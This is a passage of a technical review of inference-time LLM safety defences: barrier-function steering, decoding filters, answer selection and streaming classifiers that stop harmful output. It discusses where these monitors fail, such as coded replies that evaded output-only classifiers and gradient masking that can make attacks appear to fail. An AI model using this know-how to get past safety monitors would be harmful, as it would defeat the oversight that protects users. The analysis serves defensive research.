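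Each barrier $b_k$ is a five-layer neural network that turns a hidden state into a single number. There are four by default, with about as many trainable parameters in total as SaP. Training makes this sum small:

$$\sum_{\text{safe } h}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[-b_k(h)\big]_+ \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\text{unsafe } h} \Big[\min_k b_k(h) + \varepsilon\Big]_+$$

A safe state adds to the sum for every barrier that is negative at that state. An unsafe state adds to it unless at least one barrier is at or below $-\varepsilon$. SaP's constraints follow the same logic, but the boundaries here can curve. Tran and colleagues describe SaP's constraints as linear, which is true only in its feature space.

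### Treating successive tokens as motion

BarrierSteer treats each new token as one time step, so the state's velocity is its change since the last token, $h_t - h_{t-1}$. It assumes that the method can set this velocity to any value.

At each token it evaluates all the barriers. If none is negative, it leaves the state alone. Otherwise it looks for the velocity $u$ that solves

$$\min_u\ \lVert u - (h_t - h_{t-1}) \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla b_k(h_t)^\top u + \alpha\, b_k(h_t) \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } k$$

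and replaces $h_t$ with $h_{t-1} + u$. The product $\nabla b_k(h_t)^\top u$ is the rate at which $b_k$ changes when the state moves with velocity $u$, so the constraint is the car's speed limit again. Minimising a squared distance under linear constraints is known as a quadratic program. With a single barrier, the solution is a formula:

$$h'_t = h_t + \frac{\big[-\nabla b^\top (h_t - h_{t-1}) - \alpha\, b(h_t)\big]_+}{\lVert \nabla b \rVert^2}\, \nabla b$$

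For example, suppose each state is a pair of numbers, $b(h)$ is the first number, so that its gradient is $(1, 0)$, and $\alpha = 0.1$. The state moves from $(2, 1)$ to $(-1, 3)$, a velocity of $(-3, 2)$. The barrier's value is now $-1$, so the first entry of the velocity must be at least 0.1. The closest permitted velocity is $(0.1, 2)$, and the corrected state is $(2, 1) + (0.1, 2) = (2.1, 3)$.

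A projection would have stopped at the boundary point $(0, 3)$. BarrierSteer instead undoes all of the last move towards the unsafe region and adds a small push of $\alpha$ times the violation. Most of the correction in this example does not depend on $\alpha$, which may be why attack success fell sharply even at $\alpha = 0.001$.

If the previous state was already unsafe, BarrierSteer can leave the next one unsafe too. Suppose the state moves from $(-2, 1)$ to $(-3, 3)$. The first entry of the velocity must be at least 0.3, so the corrected state is $(-1.7, 3)$, which is still outside the safe region. If the state instead moves from $(-2, 1)$ to $(-1, 3)$, it is already moving back toward the safe region faster than the condition requires, so BarrierSteer leaves it unchanged even though it is unsafe.

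BarrierSteer corrects a state only once it is outside the safe region, whereas the car's filter starts to brake well before the wall. BarrierSteer therefore disturbs ordinary answers less, but it doesn't slow a state that is approaching the boundary from inside. Only the part of the rule for states outside the region ever applies, so a larger $\alpha$ always gives a stronger correction. Developers can change $\alpha$ without retraining anything. Higher values generally stop more attacks but cause more over-refusal and loss of ability.

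Tran and colleagues say they used $\alpha = 0.01$ for their main comparison, but their separate tests of different strengths suggest otherwise. The main results for three of the four models match the runs at $\alpha = 0.1$, and only those for Qwen2-1.5B match the runs at $\alpha = 0.01$.

The analogy is weakest on velocity. A car's next position is close to its last one, but a language model computes each token's layer-20 state from the text so far, and successive states may be too far apart for a gradient to be reliable. Tran and colleagues reply that they use the velocity only to choose a local correction, not to predict the path of the whole answer, and that they re-evaluate the barriers at every token.

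The direction of the correction seems to matter, though. In one test on Gemma-2-9B, Tran and colleagues used their barriers only to decide when to steer, and steered along a fixed direction. This reduced attack success from 19.5% to 12.5% at best, while BarrierSteer's own correction reduced it to zero.

### Merging several barriers

With several barriers, the quadratic program has several constraints and takes longer to solve. The default version of BarrierSteer avoids this by merging the barriers into one with a Log-Sum-Exp formula:

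$$B(h) = -\frac{1}{\kappa} \ln \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{-\kappa\, b_k(h)}$$

This is a smooth approximation of the smallest of the $b_k$. If two barriers have the values 1 and 2, then $B$ is 0.69 with $\kappa = 1$ and almost exactly 1 with $\kappa = 100$. $B$ is never larger than the smallest barrier, so $B(h) \ge 0$ guarantees that every barrier is non-negative. The one-barrier formula above, applied to $B$, then gives the correction.

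Combining the barriers into $B$ makes the safe region smaller. If all $K$ barriers have the same value, $B$ is lower than that value by $\ln K / \kappa$. With four barriers and $\kappa = 100$, as in the HarmBench tests, the difference is only 0.014.

Developers can also train barriers separately and merge them later. Tran and colleagues trained one barrier for each of the 14 risk categories in WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful prompts, and tested them on Qwen2-1.5B with prompts from all the categories. Without a defence, 22.8% of answers were harmful. A single barrier reduced this to 4.7% on average, so a barrier trained on one kind of harm also helped with others. Merging all 14 reduced it to 0.9%. Replacing the neural networks with flat boundaries gave 2.9%, which suggests that curvature helps but flat boundaries can achieve most of the reduction.

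Oddly, the other ways of combining the 14 barriers did worse than the merged version. Solving the full quadratic program, which the merged version only approximates, left 1.8% of answers harmful. Keeping only the two most violated barriers left 10.6% harmful, more than a typical barrier left on its own.

The choice of $\kappa$ may explain part of this. Tran and colleagues used $\kappa = 0.01$ for this test and argue that a low value takes more of the barriers into account. But with $K = 14$ barriers, $\ln K / \kappa$ is about 264. Nothing in training requires the barriers to have values in the hundreds, and unless they do, $B$ is very negative almost everywhere and the formula produces a much larger push than the separate barriers do. Some of the gain could therefore come from the larger push alone. Raising $\kappa$ to 1 increased harmful answers to 4.3%.

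A hard push would probably also damage harmless answers. Tran and colleagues report only the rate of harmful answers for the 14-barrier test. But on Gemma-2-9B, with a different set of barriers, the MMLU score was 44 at $\kappa = 1$ and 71 at $\kappa = 100$.

### How much time the formula saves

SaP needs a gradient search for each replacement state, while BarrierSteer applies a formula. Tran and colleagues timed both on Qwen2-1.5B with one Nvidia H200 chip, counting only the tokens that needed steering:

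| Method | Milliseconds per steered token |
|---|---|
| BarrierSteer, merged barriers | 2.40 |
| BarrierSteer, two most violated barriers | 29.45 |
| BarrierSteer, full quadratic program | 33.77 |
| SaP, 1 step | 139.97 |
| SaP, 100 steps | 190.67 |

BarrierSteer's default version is about 79 times as fast as SaP with 100 steps. However, SaP took 140 milliseconds even with a single step, and the other 99 steps added only about half a millisecond each. Most of SaP's time evidently goes on something other than the search that BarrierSteer's formula replaces, so a more efficient implementation of SaP might close much of the gap.

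The difference is also smaller for whole answers, because both methods do not intervene on every token and the model takes time to run. Generating answers to HarmBench's plain requests took 35.3 seconds without a defence, 39.4 seconds with BarrierSteer (12% more) and 102.1 seconds with SaP (189% more).

Merging saves more time as the number of barriers grows. With 60 barriers, the full quadratic program took 275 milliseconds per steered token and the merged version took 9.

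### What Theorem 1 guarantees

Tran and colleagues prove that the velocity $u^*$ chosen by BarrierSteer satisfies the barrier condition for the merged barrier:

$$\nabla B(h)^\top u^* + \alpha\, B(h) \ge 0$$

If states move as assumed, a control barrier function keeps any state inside the region $B \ge 0$ from leaving it. If a state is outside, each correction reduces the violation $-B$ to at most $e^{-\alpha}$ times its previous size.

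The theorem states two conditions. First, the barriers must be smooth, which Tran and colleagues ensure by building them from smooth functions. Second, the hidden state must change at a bounded rate around the current point, and the difference between successive states must approximate its motion well. They support the second condition by citing similar approximations in diffusion models rather than by measuring the error.

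The formula also has an unstated condition that the gradient of $B$ must not be zero. Where it is zero, no velocity changes $B$ to first order, so no correction can satisfy the inequality for a state outside the region.

Even where all the conditions hold, the guaranteed progress is slow. At $\alpha = 0.01$, the violation shrinks by at least 1% per token, so it could take 69 tokens to halve; at $\alpha = 0.1$, it could take 7. Real corrections can be much larger, as in the first example above, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that. A quantity that shrinks by a fixed percentage never reaches zero, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a state outside the safe region will ever enter it. The factor $e^{-\alpha}$ also depends on the inequality holding throughout a move, whereas BarrierSteer imposes it at one point and then jumps.

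Tran and colleagues state that one correction may not put the state inside the safe region, and that BarrierSteer gives no worst-case guarantee of safety. The theorem concerns a region learned from a finite set of examples, and that region may contain states that lead to kinds of harm missing from the examples. Even a state that the barriers classify correctly can lead to harmful output, because more layers process it before the model picks a token. In the smallest Llama 2, twelve layers follow the correction.

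### A barrier on the text itself

An earlier method avoids the problem of unknown motion by working on text. Miyaoka and Inoue (2024), in *CBF-LLM*, treat the text so far, $x$, as the state and the next token, $t$, as the control. The function $b(x)$ is a score from a text classifier. Before each choice, the filter tries out candidate tokens and strikes off any that fail

$$b(x + t) - b(x) \ge -\alpha\, b(x)$$

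where $x + t$ is the text with the token added. It then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. If the text scores 0.5 and $\alpha$ is 0.3, the next token must leave the score at 0.35 or higher. With $\alpha = 1$ it only has to keep the score from going negative, so the filter becomes a plain blacklist. Here a smaller $\alpha$ is stricter, the reverse of BarrierSteer, because this filter acts while the text is still inside the safe region.

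The guarantee is much firmer than BarrierSteer's. Adding a token produces a known text, so the filter can score that text directly instead of estimating its score from a gradient. If the first text has a non-negative score and an acceptable token always exists, every later text has a non-negative score too. Miyaoka and Inoue (2025) also prove, in a longer version of the work, *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, that striking off unacceptable tokens and rescaling the rest is the smallest change to the model's probabilities that satisfies the condition. They measure the change by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

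Text can satisfy a classifier without having much of the quality the classifier is meant to measure. Miyaoka and Inoue used a sentiment classifier to make Llama 3 8B write positive text, and did not test harmful requests or jailbreaks. A separate judge model, GPT-5-mini, rated the positivity of the unfiltered text at 0.24 out of 1. The filter enforced a positive score from the sentiment classifier at every setting, but GPT-5-mini's rating rose to only 0.35 to 0.39 at all but the strictest. The strictest setting reached 0.66, partly because the model produced strings of cheerful hashtags.

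The classifier was trained on whole texts, so it may misjudge unfinished ones. Miyaoka and Inoue give the example "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!", which a word-by-word filter might cut off before it turns positive. Their longer paper therefore adds a version that scores several tokens at a time. A later decoding method, *RBCBF*, combines barrier control over token probabilities with rollback to an earlier point in the answer.

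In the 2024 experiments, the barrier filter seemed to interfere less than a blacklist. It blocked 138 tokens per text at $\alpha = 0.8$ and 162 at $\alpha = 0.3$, compared with 210 for the blacklist, perhaps because it kept the text further from the boundary. The longer paper doesn't consistently support this. Its blacklist setting blocked 368 tokens, while its stricter settings blocked from 299 to more than 10,000.

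### Guarantees for an idealised transformer

BarrierSteer uses a rough model of how a token's state moves, and CBF-LLM doesn't need one. *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* (Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada, 2025) tries to derive this motion from the transformer's own equations. It treats depth as time, so that a token's state changes continuously through the network instead of jumping from layer to layer. A controller steers only the first token, while a toxicity classifier scores the last one, which determines the next word.

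The controller therefore affects the last token's score only indirectly. Moving the first token changes how fast that score changes, but does not immediately change the score itself, so the barrier condition has to account for this second-order effect. Silvestre and colleagues do not design the controller, but they prove that a suitable control exists for almost any attention weights, provided that the classifier's score can always change in some direction.

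Their condition keeps the score from crossing the safety boundary but allows it to come arbitrarily close, where a small error could push it over. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, add a minimum clearance $\varepsilon$. They use a barrier Lyapunov function, a penalty that becomes infinite as the clearance runs out:

$$V(b) = \ln \frac{b}{b - \varepsilon}$$

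Here $b$ is the distance between the toxicity score and its threshold. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the penalty rises from 0.41 at $b = 0.3$ to 2.4 at $b = 0.11$ and 4.6 at $b = 0.101$. The filter shrinks the penalty towards its value at a chosen target $b_c$, using a one-constraint formula much like BarrierSteer's. Singh and colleagues prove that $b$ then never falls below the smaller of its starting value and $b_c$.

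This result is stronger than Theorem 1 but needs more assumptions. The classifier must be twice differentiable, and its gradient must not vanish. The first token must be able to move the last one in every direction. The controller must act continuously, and its force must be unlimited because the required correction grows without bound as the gradient approaches zero. Real models have separate layers and choose tokens one at a time, and Singh and colleagues make no claims about deployed models.

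In 150 runs on a simulated transformer with two tokens, each a point on a circle, the score's median closest approach to the boundary was 0.34 with the new filter and 0.08 with the ordinary barrier filter. Neither filter let the score cross the boundary. The new filter used about 56 times as much control effort. In 1.3% of runs, it also broke the margin it was supposed to guarantee, probably because a computer updates the control in steps rather than continuously.

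The guarantee also requires that, at the start of a run, the prompt's clearance is larger than $\varepsilon$ and is not shrinking too fast. Singh and colleagues leave open what to do with prompts that fail this test, which could include those that a jailbreak has already pushed towards harm.

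## How can the generated text itself be constrained?

Miyaoka and Inoue's barrier filter scores the text itself and removes unsuitable tokens. Other defences also score text as the model generates it. If the score is bad, some try to correct the answer and others stop generation.

### What a perfect judge would achieve

Fonseca, Bell and Stoyanovich (2025), in *Safeguarding Large Language Models in Real-time with Tunable Safety-Performance Trade-offs*, start from an imaginary oracle $\Omega$, a function that takes any piece of text and returns the probability that it could cause real-world harm. A response $y$ is locally τ-safe if

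$$\Omega(y_{\le t}) < \tau \quad \text{for every } t$$

where $y_{\le t}$ is the response up to token $t$. Every unfinished version of the response has to stay below the threshold $\tau$, as well as the finished one. A model is τ-safe if all the responses it can produce are locally τ-safe.

This definition does not depend on the prompt, so no prompt, even one with an optimised suffix, can make a τ-safe model produce a response that the oracle scores at $\tau$ or above. A developer who had the oracle could check the text after each token and stop before it reached the threshold. They would not need to recognise jailbreaks, but the hard part is getting the oracle.

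Even a perfect judge of the generated text would miss some harmful replies, because the same words can mean different things after different prompts. For example, a prompt could set up a code in which kitchen ingredients stand for dangerous chemicals. The reply might then match, word for word, a recipe that another user had honestly asked for, and $\Omega$ would have to give both the same score.

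Fonseca and colleagues replace the oracle with a small neural network, $G$, that reads the model's final-layer hidden state for the latest token. They trained it on 3,900 responses, which included jailbroken answers, answers to ordinary tasks, and answers to harmful requests rewritten as good ones (donating to a charity instead of stealing from it). $G$ caught 97% of the unsafe responses outside its training data, and 88% of the responses it flagged there were unsafe.

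The guarantee no longer holds after this change, because the 97% is an average over one set of responses and an attacker only has to find responses that $G$ misses. Fonseca and colleagues write $G$ as a function of the response alone, but a hidden state also carries context from the prompt, so a different prompt can change the score of the same response.

### Redirecting an answer midway

Their defence, SafeNudge, acts when $G$ rises above $\tau$. It replaces the latest token with a sentence, hidden from the user, in which the model apologises for nearly writing something unsafe and promises a safe answer. It then repeats the last few tokens of the answer so that the visible text continues smoothly.

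SafeNudge nudges the model only once per response, because repeated nudges slowed generation. It doesn't stop an answer that turns harmful again after the nudge, so the defended model isn't τ-safe even by $G$'s scores.

To test it, Fonseca and colleagues simulated successful jailbreaks on 260 harmful requests by fixing how each answer began. They compared SafeNudge with C-FUDGE, a token filter they adapted from earlier work. C-FUDGE tries out the most probable next tokens and rules out any that would bring $G$'s score to $\tau$. If they all would, it takes the one with the lowest score. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with a separate model, Llama Guard, judging safety:

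| Method | Unsafe answers | Perplexity | Time per token, relative to no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 55.4% | 5.4 | 1.0 |
| C-FUDGE | 45.4% | 20.2 | 3.1 |
| SafeNudge | 25.0% | 6.6 | 1.3 |

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, so a high value suggests stilted writing. SafeNudge reduced unsafe answers by 30 percentage points, which is more than half of them, though Fonseca and colleagues describe this as a 30% reduction. It also added a third more time per token, a noticeable delay that they call minimal. The score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 0.61 to 0.55.

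C-FUDGE enforces the threshold at nearly every token, yet Llama Guard classified almost half of its answers as unsafe. Some of these probably come from steps where every candidate failed. The others must have satisfied $G$ at every step, which shows that a τ-safe answer can still be unsafe when a classifier replaces the oracle.

SafeNudge was much less effective on a version of the same model with its refusals removed, where the share of unsafe answers fell only from 82.7% to 72.3%. This makes sense if the nudge works by prompting the model to use its safety training.

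### Changing the odds of the next token

A jailbroken model usually still has a refusal among its options. When GCG made Vicuna-7B start an answer with "Sure", "Sorry" was still among the most probable alternatives. *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) built an early defence on this observation.

They first make an "expert", a copy of the model with light extra training on its own refusals of 36 harmful requests. At run time, both models process the prompt. SafeDecoding takes the tokens that rank highly for both, extending the two lists until they share at least five, and gives each token $x$ the score

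$$P(x) = p(x) + \alpha\,\big(p'(x) - p(x)\big)$$

where $p$ is the original model's probability and $p'$ the expert's. It then rescales the scores to add up to 1.

With $\alpha = 1$ the score is simply the expert's probability. Xu and colleagues use $\alpha = 3$, which exaggerates the difference between the models. Suppose the original gives "Sure" 0.7 and "Sorry" 0.1, while the expert gives them 0.5 and 0.3. "Sure" then scores $0.7 - 0.6 = 0.1$ and "Sorry" scores $0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7$. SafeDecoding picks "Sorry", although both models prefer "Sure". (The formula can also produce negative scores, which make no sense as probabilities. This does no harm under greedy decoding, which only looks for the highest score.)

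SafeDecoding changes only the first two tokens of an answer, on the theory that an answer that opens with a refusal will continue as one. Generation therefore takes only 3% longer on Llama 2 and 7% longer on Vicuna. Scores on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of helpfulness, fell from 6.38 to 6.07 on Llama 2 and from 6.70 to 6.63 on Vicuna. Six jailbreak methods succeeded on Vicuna between 40% and 100% of the time without the defence, and between 0% and 9% with it.

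The theory sometimes fails, because nothing constrains the answer after the second token. Xu and colleagues found that the model first refused and then complied in 31 of 250 responses, or 12%, though they call this rare. Their success rates count such responses as successful defences, because they are based on a search for refusal phrases. Their second measure is more reassuring. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of Vicuna's answers under GCG at 4.7 out of 5 without the defence and 1.12 with it, where 1 means no harm.

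### Searching within a safety budget

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, constrain the whole answer. In their method, InferenceGuard, each token can incur a safety cost, and the total must stay within a budget $d$. A tracker $z$ records what is left:

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma}, \qquad z_0 = d$$

Here $c_t$ is the cost of token $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that gives later costs less weight. With $\gamma = 1$, a budget of 10 and costs of 4 and 3, the tracker is at 3. An answer gets an infinite penalty if its tracker reaches zero, and otherwise a penalty that depends only on how unhelpful it is.

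More common methods limit the average cost, which is a weaker requirement. If half of a model's answers cost 0 and half cost 20, the average is 10, so the model meets a budget of 10 even though half its answers exceed it. Ji and colleagues want answers to stay within budget "almost surely", which in mathematics means with probability 1.

The best rule for choosing tokens provably stays within the budget with probability 1 if its expected penalty is finite, because any chance of an infinite penalty would make the expected penalty infinite. This result therefore assumes that some way of answering within the budget exists. The assumption is plausible, since a refusal would usually qualify, but it depends on the model and the cost function.

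The proof also assumes that costs are never negative, because otherwise an answer could exceed the budget and later come back under it. The model's internal state must contain everything that determines future costs, and the penalty and the way states change must meet technical conditions such as continuity. "Safe" means only that the total cost stays within budget, and in the experiments the cost function is itself a trained model.

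InferenceGuard only approximates the theorem's rule. It samples several continuations of the answer, keeps the most promising few and repeats. A small critic network uses the model's internal state to predict whether the budget will last to the end. If the critic predicts that a continuation will exceed the budget, InferenceGuard gives that continuation a large finite penalty instead of the infinite one. If every continuation fails, it bars the tokens that failed at each position and samples again.

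On a standard set of safety prompts, 91.04% of answers from Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training, stayed within budget, compared with 100% from Beaver-7B-v3, which has had safety training. A 9% failure rate is far short of "almost surely" and shows how much the approximation gives up. The cost model that set the constraint was also used to score the answers, so neither figure would include harm it fails to detect. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks to future work.

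### Choosing among complete answers

InferenceGuard's critic needs the model's internal states, which a company that rents a model over the internet doesn't have. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Safety Game*, work with complete answers instead. Their method collects several candidates, adds a safe fallback such as a refusal, and scores each one for helpfulness and risk. If $M_i$ is how much more helpful candidate $i$ is than the fallback, and $\Delta_i$ how much riskier, the method chooses probabilities $\pi_i$ that solve

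$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_i \pi_i M_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i \pi_i \Delta_i \le T$$

It then draws one answer according to these probabilities. If it finds no solution, it returns the fallback.

This cap applies to the average risk, the kind of limit Ji and colleagues wanted to avoid. Suppose answer A has $M = 4$ and $\Delta = 3$, answer B has $M = 1$ and $\Delta = 0$, and the cap $T$ is 2. The best solution gives A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3, for an average risk of exactly 2. Two users in three then receive an answer whose risk is above the cap. For developers who want repeatable behaviour, Nguyen and Tran-Thanh suggest always returning the most probable answer. Here that is A, which would raise the average risk to 3, above the cap.

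The evidence offered for averaging in Safety Game is a comparison on 440 unsafe instructions, each with 16 ready-made responses scored for risk by Llama Guard. Safety Game chose a response that human annotators considered safe for 419 instructions. The best simple rule, which discards candidates above a fixed risk and takes the most helpful of the rest, did so for 338.

The method also has a guarantee that accounts for scoring errors. If every risk score is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, enforcing a cap of $T - 2\varepsilon$ keeps the true average risk within $T$. The factor of 2 is needed because $\Delta_i$ is a difference between two scores, each of which may be off by $\varepsilon$. The guarantee depends on knowing $\varepsilon$, and a prompt can distort the scores enough to make the error as large as the scale allows.

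By default the model scores its own candidates. The software prompts it to judge whether an answer is helpful and whether it is harmful, then compares the probabilities of "YES" and "NO". This doesn't require access to the weights, but it does need token probabilities, which a text-only interface doesn't provide. It also needs a model that can judge answers well. With self-scoring, Llama 2 7B gave unsafe responses to 5.1% of the 440 instructions, compared with 27.2% under the best competing selection rule. The much smaller Llama 3.2 1B gave unsafe responses to 41.5%, a higher rate than under any competing rule. None of these tests used optimised jailbreaks.

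### Stopping the stream

Anthropic uses classifiers that stop an answer without trying to improve it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. Developers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and language models use it to generate a large set of training examples for two classifiers. One reads the prompt, and the other reads the answer as it streams to the user.

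After each token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the output if the estimate passes a threshold. The system can therefore stop an answer before it reaches the harmful part, sooner than with Fonseca and colleagues' oracle, which evaluates only the text so far.

The first prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product. A later version, with a constitution about chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Testing also exposed a flaw outside the classifiers that, for a time, let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

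*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers got past this design with coded replies, which look harmless to a classifier that can't see the prompt. The researchers replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the prompt. This was more robust but used 50% more compute.

To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues run a linear probe before a larger classifier. The probe multiplies the hidden states from all layers, which the model has already computed, by learned weights and adds up the results. They estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token, while even a 4-billion-parameter classifier takes about 8 billion. If the probe's score is high, a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and a weighted average of the two scores determines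 whether to stop the exchange.

Training the probe raises a problem, because the examples have one label for a whole exchange. Imagine two answers with the same harmless opening, only one of which turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe's estimate for that opening towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the error at each token $t$ by

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s}}$$

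where $\bar z_t$ is the probe's score averaged over the last 16 tokens. Tokens that look harmless to the probe get very little weight, so it can score the opening as harmless at almost no penalty. A confident false alarm gets a large weight. The averaging also prevents one odd token from stopping an answer.

Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems, with compute given relative to their re-creation of the older design:

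| System | Added compute | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The last row comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the system scored without intervening. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added compute at about 1% of that needed to run Claude Opus 4, and describes the refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. That comparison is generous, because the re-created older design refused only 0.073%. Two of the newer systems refused less than the final one. The large saving in compute is a clearer improvement than the drop in refusals.

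### What Anthropic runs now

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* states that classifiers check every request to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 and can block an answer partway through. The classifiers cover offensive hacking, biology, attempts to copy the model by training on its outputs, and some work on building advanced AI. They also check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a web page can trigger a block. Anthropic also runs such checks on Claude Opus 5 and 5.5.

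When a request is blocked, Anthropic's apps by default send it to a less capable model (Opus 5 for biology, Opus 4.8 for hacking) and tell the user about the switch, so the user often still gets an answer. Developers who use the model directly have to set this up themselves, or the request stops there.

The refusal rate of 0.05% doesn't carry over to these models, because refusal rates depend heavily on what the constitution forbids. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing this would turn away many legitimate users. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier on a more detailed constitution, which reduced switches on biology questions by about 85%. Professional work in virology, toxicology and drug design remained blocked.

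### Access, delay and repair

| Defence | Access it needs | Reported or likely cost | What it does about unsafe text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeNudge | Hidden states, control over decoding | 32% more time per token | Redirects the answer once |
| SafeDecoding | Weights to train the expert, then token probabilities | 3–7% more time | Favours a refusal in the first two tokens |
| InferenceGuard | Internal states, control over decoding | Several continuations at each stage | Searches for a safer continuation |
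| Safety Game | Candidate answers and a way to score them | Several complete answers, plus scoring | Picks another answer or the fallback |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | Hidden states for the probe, text for the classifier | About 1% more compute | Stops the answer |

These overheads come from different models and machines, so small differences between them mean little. Safety Game also delays the first word, because it must generate and score every candidate before showing anything, which rules out streaming. SafeNudge and Anthropic's classifiers let the user read along but can't take back words already on the screen, so they have to catch a harmful answer before it becomes useful. In Fonseca and colleagues' tests, $G$ began to flag jailbroken answers within 5 to 20 tokens.

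A repaired answer still comes from a model responding to the jailbreak prompt, and a quarter of SafeNudge's answers remained unsafe. Stopping the response avoids this risk, but any detector can raise false alarms, and these then leave harmless requests unanswered. Passing flagged requests to a weaker model reduces this problem, as long as the weaker model lacks the dangerous ability.

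## What does a constraint do to the gradients an attacker uses?

Every defence described so far acts somewhere between the user's input and the finished text, and a gradient-based attack has to calculate slopes along that path. By the chain rule, the slope from the input to the attacker's score is the product of the slopes of the steps between them. If raising an input number by 0.01 raises a hidden number by 0.02, the first slope is 2. If raising that hidden number by 0.01 raises the attacker's score by 0.03, the second slope is 3, and the slope from input to score is 6.

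Hidden states are lists, so the slopes between two of them form a table, called the Jacobian matrix. A constraint that turns a state $h$ into $h'$ adds one such table, $J$, to the chain:

$$\nabla_h s = J^\top\, \nabla_{h'} s$$

Here $s$ is the attacker's score. The constraint does not change the gradient at a point where $J$ is the identity matrix, and if $J$ is zero, no gradient passes through that state.

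A search turned up no published measurements of $J$ for SaP, activation capping or BarrierSteer, so we can only infer their effect on gradients from their formulas. Chen and colleagues and Tran and colleagues ran gradient-based attacks and reported the success rates, but did not describe the gradients. Tran and colleagues also ran an attack that adapts to the defended model, but did not say whether it uses gradients. Lu and colleagues tested activation capping on 1,100 prompts from an existing collection of role-play jailbreaks, which don't require gradients.

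### What a clamp removes

Activation capping is a clamp that enforces a minimum $\tau$ along a direction $v$. When the clamp is inactive, $h' = h$ and $J$ is the identity matrix $I$, which changes nothing. When it is active,

$$h' = h + (\tau - \langle h, v\rangle)\,v, \qquad J = I - vv^\top$$

The table $vv^\top$ extracts a list's component along $v$, so subtracting it from $I$ deletes that component.

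In the earlier example, with $v = (1, 0)$ and $\tau = 3$, the cap moves $(1, 2)$ to $(3, 2)$. Its Jacobian is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the score has slopes of 5 and 4 with respect to the two numbers in the corrected state, its slopes with respect to the original state are 0 and 4. The attacker loses the gradient for the first number only.

That zero is correct. Raising the first number from 1 to 1.1 has no effect, because the cap sets it to 3 either way. Raising it from 1 to 4 would have an effect, since $(4, 2)$ passes through untouched, but the gradient at $(1, 2)$ contains no trace of this. (Exactly at the threshold, the slopes on the two sides differ and the derivative doesn't exist. Software simply picks a value.)

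A state in the smallest Llama 2 has 4,096 independent directions, and a clamp removes the gradient along only one of them, $v$. But designers choose $v$ because it matters for harmful answers, so the removed component could carry a large share of the attacker's signal. Finding out how large would require measuring it.

Capping several layers removes more gradient directions than capping one. Each active clamp removes at most one independent direction per token, so eight in a row can remove at most eight.

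### Walls, corners and SaP's search

The rule for a clamp also holds for exact projection onto any flat wall, if "nearest" means nearest in ordinary (Euclidean) distance. The derivative removes the direction perpendicular to the wall and keeps the rest. If the nearest point lies where several walls meet, it removes the direction perpendicular to each one.

For example, if a state has two numbers and both must be at least 3, the defence moves $(1, 2)$ to the corner $(3, 3)$. It moves every nearby state to the same point, so the whole gradient is zero. This takes as many linear constraints as there are dimensions, so a state with 4,096 dimensions would need 4,096 of them. A few dozen would leave the gradient intact in most directions.

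SaP doesn't follow this rule exactly, partly because it measures distance by adding up absolute changes. Suppose there is a single wall, $h_1 + 2h_2 \le 4$, and the state is $(4, 2)$, which exceeds the limit by 4. The nearest safe point in ordinary distance is $(3.2, 0.4)$. By SaP's measure it is $(4, 0)$, because lowering the second number reduces the excess twice as fast as lowering the first. Each version has one direction in which a small move of the state doesn't change the result. That direction is $(1, 2)$ with ordinary distance and $(0, 1)$, a change to the second number alone, with SaP's measure.

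The folds in SaP's walls are another reason. Near a fold, a state can have two equally close safe points, so a tiny change in the state can make the exact solution jump from one to the other.

The search causes the biggest departure. Chen and colleagues take 100 gradient steps to reduce a piecewise-linear penalty built from absolute values, weighted sums and functions that cut off at zero, so each step is constant within a small region and changes abruptly at its edge.

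Suppose a simplified search raises a number in steps of 0.3 until it is at least 3. The search stops at 3.1 if it starts from 1, and at 3.15 if it starts from 1.05. The slope here is therefore 1, whereas an exact clamp would have a slope of 0. Over a wider range of starting values, the result rises and falls in a sawtooth pattern, always between 3 and 3.3.

If SaP's search starts from the original state and takes plain gradient steps, its Jacobian is also the identity almost everywhere, but its output jumps at many points. The gradient would be nonzero and accurate for tiny changes, but misleading for larger ones.

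If the tester's software treats the result of the search as a constant, no gradient reaches the input through that state. A gradient-based attack could then fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the safe region.

### BarrierSteer's smooth barriers and abrupt switch

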